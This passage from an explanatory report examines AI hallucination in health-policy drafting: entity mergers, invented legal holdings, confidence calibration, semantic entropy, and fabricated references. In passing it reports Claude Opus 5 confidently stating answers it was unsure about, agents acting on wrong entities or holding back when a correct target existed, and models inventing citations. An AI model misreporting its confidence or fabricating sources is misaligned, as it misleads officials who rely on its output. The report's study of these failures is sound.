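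| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would identify | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The two scores rank the models differently. Llama beats Tulu on FActScore because it copies more sentences from the passages, but it is worse at telling different people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

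Mergers probably don't explain the whole gap. Under FActScore, a fact counts as correct if any Wikipedia page supports it, while under D-FActScore the support must come from a single person's page, so a correct fact that appears only on another page also widens the gap. This may explain why ChatGPT has a gap of 6.2 points even though it kept nearly all the people separate. Chiang and Lee also ran an automated version of the scoring on five models and all 500 names, and its main set-up gave smaller gaps of 1.5 to 8.6 points. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are best read as historical, but the flaw in checking facts one at a time doesn't depend on the model.

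The same flaw can affect a briefing about health agencies. Suppose a model retrieves pages about NICE and NIHR and writes:

"The National Institute began work in 1999. It writes guidelines for health and social care in England and judges whether new medicines are worth their cost. It also funds clinical trials and pays to train researchers."

Three of the paragraph's five facts are about NICE, which began work in 1999, writes the guidelines and judges the medicines. The other two are about NIHR, which funds the trials and trains the researchers. Someone who checks each fact separately will find a page that supports it, so the FActScore is 5 ÷ 5, or 100%. But a reader would think the paragraph describes one body. D-FActScore checks all five facts against NICE, because NICE matches the most, and gives 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Although no single sentence says so, the merger also suggests that the body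 judging a medicine may have paid for its trial, so a minister could reasonably worry about a conflict of interest that doesn't exist.

This merger depends on the shortened name. If the paragraph had said "NICE" throughout, a checker would have tested the statement that NICE funds clinical trials and could have found it false. Writing names in full therefore exposes some mergers between similarly named bodies. It doesn't help with Dick Hanley, because both men have the same full name. Only an identifier or a description can distinguish them, and a register of the document's entities can supply both.

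Adding citations doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers often measure citation recall, the share of sentences that have a citation and whose cited documents support them. Every sentence in the example could correctly cite a page about NICE or NIHR, giving a false paragraph a citation recall of 100%. Chiang and Lee argue that this can happen, but they didn't observe near-perfect citations alongside frequent mergers, because their models' citation recall was only 55% to 73%.

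Checks on single facts also miss false connections between facts about the same thing. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in a misleading order without changing the events themselves. They tested whether automatic checkers gave the accurate versions higher scores. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, FActScore got 50.45, and GPT-4o-mini got only 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once. A health briefing could mislead in the same way by reporting that a county introduced home visits and readmissions fell, when the fall came first.

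A paragraph can be false even when every fact and citation in it is correct, so reviewers also have to check whether the facts belong to the same organisation, person or study.

### What newer models do with shared names

Recent models are very good at telling namesakes apart when asked to and given evidence. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models (three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the small open model Qwen3-8B) whether pairs of records from the history of the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five of the pairs, the records referred to different people with identical names, so the models gave 25 answers about namesakes.

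Given only the names, the models got none of the 25 answers right, but some of these misses were abstentions, since the models could answer that a pair was ambiguous. Gemini and two of the GPT-5.6 versions abstained on every pair, while Qwen merged all five. When the researchers added a short description of each person based on historical sources, the models got 24 of the 25 right and abstained once.

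On the full set of 108 pairs with descriptions, the commercial models were right at least 99% of the time and Qwen 88%. All 13 of Qwen's errors merged two different people. It had kept ten of those pairs apart when the researchers showed it the descriptions without the names. Its overall accuracy was also higher without names, at 94%, although that difference could be due to chance. These errors suggest that a shared name can lead a weaker model to merge two people even when the evidence indicates that they are different.

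Chen and Zhang's models had an easier job than a model drafting a briefing, because the question warned them that two people might be involved. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested, without such a warning, agents, which are models that can operate software such as email and calendars. An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" may correctly decide to send an email but send it to the wrong Alex. The researchers call this an entity binding failure.

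One study tested five models on 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Each model attempted every task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Some tasks were unambiguous. Others involved shared names, several versions of a document, references that depended on time, similar customer accounts, near-duplicate records, or one name used across several systems. In the remaining tasks, the instruction did not contain enough information to identify the target.

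The agents chose the right tool every time, but with the four methods that required them to act, they acted on the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of runs. The error rate was 26% whether or not the agent was shown a list of possible targets. Tasks that depended on time went wrong in 90% to 100% of runs, often because the agent rescheduled the wrong launch event. Shared names and names used across systems each led to errors in 20% of runs. The agents made no errors with document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicates.

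The other two methods allowed the agent to ask a question or hold back. In the first, the agent was told to act only if the best candidate was convincing and clearly ahead of the next. In the second, it also had to record the evidence for its choice. Both methods eliminated wrong-entity actions, but the agents completed only 32% of tasks with the first and 26% with the second, against about 74% with the methods that required action. Judging by the published scores, in 60% or more of runs these agents held back even though the task had a correct target.

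The error rates partly reflect the test design, because any action counted as an error when an instruction didn't identify a target, and four of the methods required the agent to act. Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe their figures as diagnostic and warn against reading them as rates for real workplaces. The results on time are still relevant to policy work, where a writer often has to work out which year's guideline, budget or agency a sentence refers to. The perfect score on document versions is less reassuring, because the agents could see details such as dates and owners, whereas a model given a passage from the middle of a guideline may not see its date.

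None of these studies measured how often models merge health organisations. Chiang and Lee tested biographies, Chen and Zhang tested historical figures, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri list medical records among the areas they left out. Their results show that mergers happen and which conditions make them more likely, but not how often a model confuses NICE with NIHR, a pilot with a national programme, or one edition of a guideline with the next.

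### When a real case gets a holding it doesn't contain

Court documents also contain a related error that is easy to mistake for a merger. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina publicly reprimanded a government lawyer over a brief he had drafted with AI. The lawsuit challenged a change to the medicines covered by TRICARE, the US military's health programme. The lawyer testified that he had accidentally saved another file over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. He did not check the quotations before the brief went to the court.

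The brief cited three real appeals court decisions to argue for limiting the evidence the court could consider. It said that in *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal Co.*, the appeals court had explained that "mere allegations" could not show that an agency's record was incomplete. The opinion doesn't contain that phrase or address the point. The brief also said that *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* had upheld a refusal to admit extra evidence, but it did not. For *Sierra Club v. Department of the Interior*, the brief cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

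In *Fivehouse*, the court found that the holdings were missing from the cited opinions, and it did not trace them to any others. The citations are therefore unsupported, and some include invented quotations. If the brief had merged two cases, each statement would have been true of one of them. For example, if someone swapped the outcomes of the two New York Planned Parenthood cases, a checker could correct the error by returning each outcome to its own case.

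The difference affects which check works. A docket number can expose a merger of two cases with the same name, but it wouldn't have exposed the errors in *Fivehouse*, where the citations led to the right decisions. Checking the legal argument wouldn't have revealed them either, because the court considered the brief's legal contentions valid. The opposing side found them by comparing the brief with the opinions.

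## Why the errors sound as certain as the facts

The invented quotations in the *Fivehouse* brief looked like any other quotations. People who are guessing often slow down, hedge or leave out details, which listeners can notice. A language model's prose usually lacks these signs. The model may still have some information about how likely it is to be wrong, but that information mostly doesn't show in the text.

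### Probability, stated confidence and tone

Suppose the official drafting the county's briefing asks a model how much home visits cut heart failure readmissions. As it writes, the model assigns "30%" an internal probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest over other figures. If the official then asks how sure it is, its stated confidence might be "90%". That answer is more generated text and need not match the 0.4. The tone of the original answer can also convey certainty, as in "A randomised trial found that home visits cut readmissions by 30%."

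Someone who reads the briefing has only its tone to show how confident the model was. Chat programs don't normally display internal probabilities, and the official has to think to ask the model how confident it is. The tone can also misrepresent how sure the model is. In its alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

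A model divides its internal probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "30%" and "three in ten", so the probability of one wording is not quite the probability that the answer is right. With multiple-choice questions, researchers avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short written answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024).

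### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 statements at 90% confidence, about 90 of them are true.

Take a model that makes 200 statements about health programmes, half at 90% confidence and half at 60%. Of the first hundred, 70 are right. Of the second hundred, 55 are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

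ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over every group m

nₘ is the number of statements in a group and N is the total number of statements. The model's ECE is (100 ÷ 200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100 ÷ 200) × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125, so its confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Someone who trusted the model's 90% confidence would expect 10 errors in the first 100 statements, but there are 30.

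A low ECE can be useless on its own. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help readers find the false statements. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a score called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

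### What models report when asked

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model that rated its certainty at 100 every time, which equals its error rate.

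| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it had always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its confidence ratings were about as badly calibrated as if it had given the maximum rating every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on this comparison. Boie and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from how each model uses a 0–100 scale. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

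The results by specialty matter more for health policy because social and preventive medicine, one of the 20 specialties, is probably the closest to what a health department does. The models had their lowest accuracy in that subject and were systematically overconfident. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.141 there, compared with 0.041 for questions about skin. However, Boie and colleagues didn't control for difficulty and used only 100 questions per specialty.

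Confidence ratings can also look well calibrated on average while barely separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher, which the researchers counted as high, on 232 of 237 questions. It got 165 of those 232 right, or 71%. It gave high ratings to 99% of its correct answers and 94% of its wrong ones. The other three systems gave high ratings to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers.

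Internal probabilities are somewhat more reliable than stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Internal probabilities scored better in every model tested, though for GPT-4o the score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma 2-9b, a weak model, even internal probabilities scored 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by claiming 50% confidence in every answer.

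### Where the information gets lost

Part of the problem seems to arise in the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the probabilities the base model assigned to its answers on exam questions closely matched how often those answers were right, and that the match became much worse after this training.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two explanations for the confident tone. First, developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so the training could teach a model to write more convincingly than its knowledge justifies. Second, once a model has written "30%", the most likely continuation is text that supports 30%, whatever probability the figure had at the start. They didn't test either explanation. The second would apply to any model that answers first and explains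 afterwards, so better preference data wouldn't fix it.

### What readers infer

Steyvers and colleagues directly tested how readers judge these answers. They showed each of 301 people in the United States 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions in a few words. The participants never saw the probability that the model assigned to its own answer.

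In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well the models' internal probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and question type | AUC of internal probability | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

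The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. They also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected the accuracy these models reach on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't so easily explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on guessing the overall success rate.

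People who thought they knew a topic did little better than those who didn't. For GPT-3.5, participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, and the difference could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so the result is little guide to how well a cardiologist would judge a claim about heart failure, but it is a warning for generalist officials who feel they know a subject.

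The second experiment, with 179 other people, tested three openings, "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", each followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of the long and short explanations were 115 and 34 words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

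The main pattern held for all three models and both kinds of question, so it is less likely to be a fluke. But one team ran all the experiments, and the models are now old. The experiments also used short questions and did not test how people read something as long as a ten-page briefing.

A formatted reference may affect readers in the same way as a long explanation, but more strongly, though this is an inference because these experiments didn't include references. A person who writes "volume 14, pages 211–219" has usually had the article open, so readers reasonably treat such detail as a sign that the writer looked. A language model produces page numbers as easily as the rest of the sentence.

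A drafter can also write that home visits "may" cut readmissions, but no citation style allows "possibly volume 14". Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled the titles of well-known papers far better than their co-authors or page numbers, yet a reference list prints all these details the same way. A reader who doubts the 30% figure will look for a citation and may stop doubting once they find one, just when checking it would have been worthwhile.

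### Asking the same question several times

If a model's own account of its confidence is unreliable, one alternative is to ask it the same question several times and check whether its answers change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A model tends to repeat an answer it has learned and to give different answers when it is guessing.

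Suppose software queries a model ten times about how much home visits cut readmissions in a particular trial. The model will word the same answer in different ways, so the software first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, as "by 30%" and "by three in ten" do. Another language model can judge this. Say the groups are four answers of 30%, three of 20%, two of 15%, and one of no effect.

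The software then measures how spread out the groups are. If p is the share of answers in a group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over every group

With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is about 1.85. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different ones would give 3.32. The researcher picks a cut-off and treats answers above it as probable guesses. (This is the simple version. The full one weights each answer by the model's internal probability instead of counting it once.)

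Grouping by meaning is the important step because, without it, the software would count ten phrasings of one correct answer as disagreement and flag a fact the model had learned.

Semantic entropy works for answers that the model invents at random. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which would have shown that it was guessing. But if the model answers "30%" ten times and the true figure is 20%, the semantic entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

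Consistent errors are not unusual, since a model can repeat a mistake from its training text every time. It could also merge two entities consistently. If a search returns the same mixture of pages about NICE and NIHR each time, the model may well combine them in the same way, and its answers will agree.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) estimated models' confidence from the agreement between their repeated answers, using a measure based on entropy. The strongest models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy on these problems but were still overconfident by this measure because they kept giving the same wrong answers. Smaller models were worse. So although disagreement between repeated answers is a good reason to distrust them, agreement is only weak evidence that they are true.

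### Would more doubt help?

The obvious remedy is for developers to make models express doubt more often, or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame ordinary grading for discouraging this, and at least one prominent benchmark now grades differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions with the help of an automated system, on subjects that include health and law. The models answer without web search, under an instruction that declining is better than being wrong. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining or giving a partly correct answer scores zero:

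score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A model with a rate of 50% may therefore be wrong on far fewer than half of all questions. The table converts the published rates and scores into approximate results per 100 questions. The first five rows use the original questions, and the last row uses a version from October 2026 that dropped questions most models had mastered.

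| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |

When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Models have improved quickly since then, mostly by knowing more. Fable 5.1, though, gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the benchmark, reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and that the two increases cancelled out.

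Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that the newest models differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 has the highest score and accuracy, but it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions they didn't get right, which means at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions overall, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. But they also gave fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, while neither Gemini model can have got more than about two thirds right, since neither reached the top three scores.

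Which of these is better depends on how much harm an error would do. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, a one-point penalty per error corresponds to a confidence level of 50%. A county about to spend $500,000 a year might want at least 90%, which corresponds to a nine-point penalty. Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below a model that declined everything, though it might have declined more often with a stricter instruction. The extra correct answers are probably worth the extra errors in a first scan of the literature, where someone will open every source.

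A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly all of them. The benchmark also mostly avoids questions about publication details, so a good score doesn't mean that a model won't invent references.

A model also has to hedge selectively, because if it hedged every sentence, readers would trust the true statements less along with the false ones. On the Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o gave a low confidence rating to just 4 of its 71 wrong answers, so checking only the low-rated answers would have missed the other 67. Boie and colleagues suggest that well-calibrated ratings could trigger a human review or make a model withhold its answer, but they note that any threshold will also hold back some correct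 answers, and that no single threshold suits every use.

Readers seem to notice hedges. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answers of all three models. Boie and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which expressions of uncertainty reduced people's overreliance on a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a model whose hedges followed its internal probability, by keeping only the responses whose wording matched that probability. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates moved closer to the models' real accuracy.

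Participants could see that an answer was doubtful, but their own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions.

An official can check a claim by opening the cited study, and a hedge in a policy document is useful if it makes someone do that. But the hedge could easily disappear first. "I'm not certain, but one trial may have found a 30% reduction" is a clumsy sentence for a briefing, and a drafter tidying the text will be tempted to keep only the 30% figure.

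## How often models fabricate references, and how many reach published research

An invented reference can read like a real one. In September 2026, Topaz and colleagues published results on how often 26 models from eight developers invented references when working without web search. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026.

### What 26 models did when asked for a missing reference

The 69 test passages, each with one reference removed, came from published papers in ten areas of biomedicine, including public health. The models had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI. The researchers repeated the request with two versions of the prompt, collected 24,518 usable responses and sorted them into four classes.

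| Class | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

A verifiable reference can still contain errors. Topaz and colleagues also compared the journal, year and authors with the real record, and only 14.9% of all responses were right in every field. Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. The models usually gave the correct first author and invented the others, as GPT-4.1 often did in Niimi's test.

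| Model | Verifiable, share of all responses | Authors right, share of verifiable references | Right in every field, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

These three models would score about equally on whether the papers they cited existed, but Sonnet 4.5 got the authors wrong in most of its verifiable references. Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct references, at 54.6%, and 11 of the 26 models had less than 10%.

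Models varied widely around the 55.4% average. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of its responses, while Ministral 3B, a very small model, did so in 98.4% and never produced a verifiable reference. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses and got every field right in 31.8%. These figures are a better guide to current use than the overall average, though the five models also differed from one another.

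The researchers were strict about a reference's details, but they counted any real paper as verifiable, whether or not it supported the passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference they had removed was a fabricated one they had found in print, so the model had no real reference to recall. Adjusting the results for the mix of passages did not change the conclusions.

### How the denominator changes the rate

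Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of requests, partly because it declined 52.1% of them, saying that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic details. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses but declined fewer than 3% of requests, so at most 13.4% of the references it supplied were fabricated, a smaller share than for Opus 4.8.

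The relevant figure depends on who is using it. An official who receives a finished briefing sees only the references that the model supplied, so the 21.3% applies. An official choosing a model to work with may reasonably prefer the one that often declines, because after a refusal they know to search for a source themselves. Apart from Opus 4.8, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often, in 14.9% of its responses.

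Rates per reference also look better than rates per document. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five people put questions to ChatGPT about 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines and received 2,736 references in 350 answers. Only 7.1% of the references were fabricated and 49.3% were fully correct. But just 8% of the answers had a reference list with no errors at all. (ChatGPT can search the web, so the 7.1% shouldn't be compared with rates for models working from memory.)

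A model can also keep its fabrication rate low by being vague. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* evaluates models on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them only mentioned a guideline in general terms. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39. OpenEvidence, a medical tool that retrieves literature before it answers, gave 47 citations, all of which the reviewers could verify.

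### The newest models

Topaz and colleagues ran their last tests in July 2026, so their results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Nobody seems to have published a comparable biomedical test of these models yet. The closest newer evidence is about Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models questions based on real court decisions and checked every section of law the models cited against a database of Thai statutes.

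The best models almost never invented a section, even from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The worst model, the small Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53.0% of those it cited.

This is progress, but it may not carry over to medical papers. Sections of a statute are normally numbered in order, so a model can cite a section that exists using only the law's name and rough length, without having learned what the section contains. It has no similar way to work out the title and co-authors of a trial paper.

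Models can also cite a real section of law that is the wrong one for the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues scored how well the cited sections matched those the court had relied on, with 1 for a perfect match. Working from memory, the large providers' models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Some of the unmatched sections may still have been relevant, since a court doesn't list every law that bears on a case. Even so, the strongest models seem much better at citing laws that exist than at citing the laws that decide the question.

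### What raises or lowers the rate

The topic affects how often models fabricate references, as Naser's comparison of recent and foundational work suggested. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other covering only digital treatments, such as apps. They searched for all 176 references by hand and found that 35 (19.9%) did not exist.

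| Disorder | Fabricated in the overview | Fabricated in the review of digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

GPT-4o did best on major depression, the most studied of the three disorders, with both prompts. Asking for a narrower review sharply raised the fabrication rate for binge eating disorder but not for body dysmorphic disorder, and the overall difference between the two kinds of review could be due to chance. Each rate comes from a single text, so one bad session could account for a high figure.

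These results seem much better than those of Topaz and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o gave a verifiable reference in only 47.1% of responses. The difference comes largely from how the studies defined a valid reference. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched a publication, even if the DOI was wrong. Only 84 of their 176 references (47.7%) were real papers with a correct DOI. The two tests used different tasks, so the close match between 47.7% and 47.1% is partly luck.

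Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested models on a narrower specialty, intensive care for patients with brain injuries and strokes. In March 2026 they asked three models, with web search switched off, for ten references on each of ten topics. They asked for work from 2020 or later and told the models not to fabricate. Two specialists checked the 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They found errors in 55.0% of the references, and 28.3% of the 300 were completely fabricated. The fabrication rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

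Together, the three models fabricated half of their references on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once, compared with 6.7% of those on managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. Seifi and Seyfi point out that large, well-known trials cover blood pressure, while the monitoring field has no large randomised trials and uses inconsistent terms. That fits the idea that models recall what their training text repeats. But Seifi and Seyfi proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each model supplied only ten references per topic. Grok-4 fabricated nine out of ten on some topics and none on another, so a single session is a poor guide to how a model handles a topic.

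Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used four systems to generate 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims. An official who asks for "at least 20 peer-reviewed sources" may get more invented ones, but dropping the requirement could leave claims with no source to check.

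Early models often fabricated a larger share of their references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references in its literature reviews and GPT-4 invented 18%.

### How many invented references reach print

These tests measure what models generate. Authors, referees and editors can remove invented references before publication, so the share in published papers should be much lower.

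Topaz and several of the same colleagues measured this in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software checked about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. It compared each printed reference with the record for its identifier. When the two disagreed, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and only as a reference error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

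The audit checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. Most affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more.

*The Lancet*'s figures don't show how much the fabricated references mattered. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, calling the audit "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health evidence, said the published letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

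*LLM hallucinations in the wild* statistically analyzes 111 million references from four archives. Three of them, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review. The fourth is a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. The researchers searched two large databases for every title, removed entries that weren't academic references, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again. They then searched Google Scholar for the titles they still hadn't found.

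Some real references always fail such a search because a title is garbled or no database lists the work. The researchers therefore didn't label any single reference as invented. They measured the share of titles they couldn't match before language models came into wide use, and attributed the later increase to the models:

estimated share of invented references = share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models

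Suppose 1.0% of an archive's references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025. The estimate would be 0.4%, even though nobody could say which unmatched references were the invented ones. (The study uses a regression, but the idea is the same.)

By August 2025, the estimates were 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN. The researchers assumed these trends would last until December and estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025. They were mostly spread thinly across many papers.

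Peer review removed few of the invented references. The researchers tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented ones remained in the published versions. Rates were markedly lower in journals in the top tenth by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but showed no clear trend in between.

### Why the two totals are so far apart

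The totals of 4,046 and 146,932 cover different archives and periods, so a better comparison is the rate in PubMed Central, which both studies examined. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It could check about 39 references in the average paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references it checked were fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

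| | *Lancet* audit | *LLM hallucinations in the wild* |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | Those with a PubMed number | All academic references with a usable title |
| What it counts | Individual references that fail several checks | The rise in unmatched titles since language models spread |
| Main reason it could be too low | It excludes references without a PubMed number | It accepts invented titles that several papers cite |
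| Main reason it could be too high | Some flagged references are real | Other causes may have raised the unmatched share |

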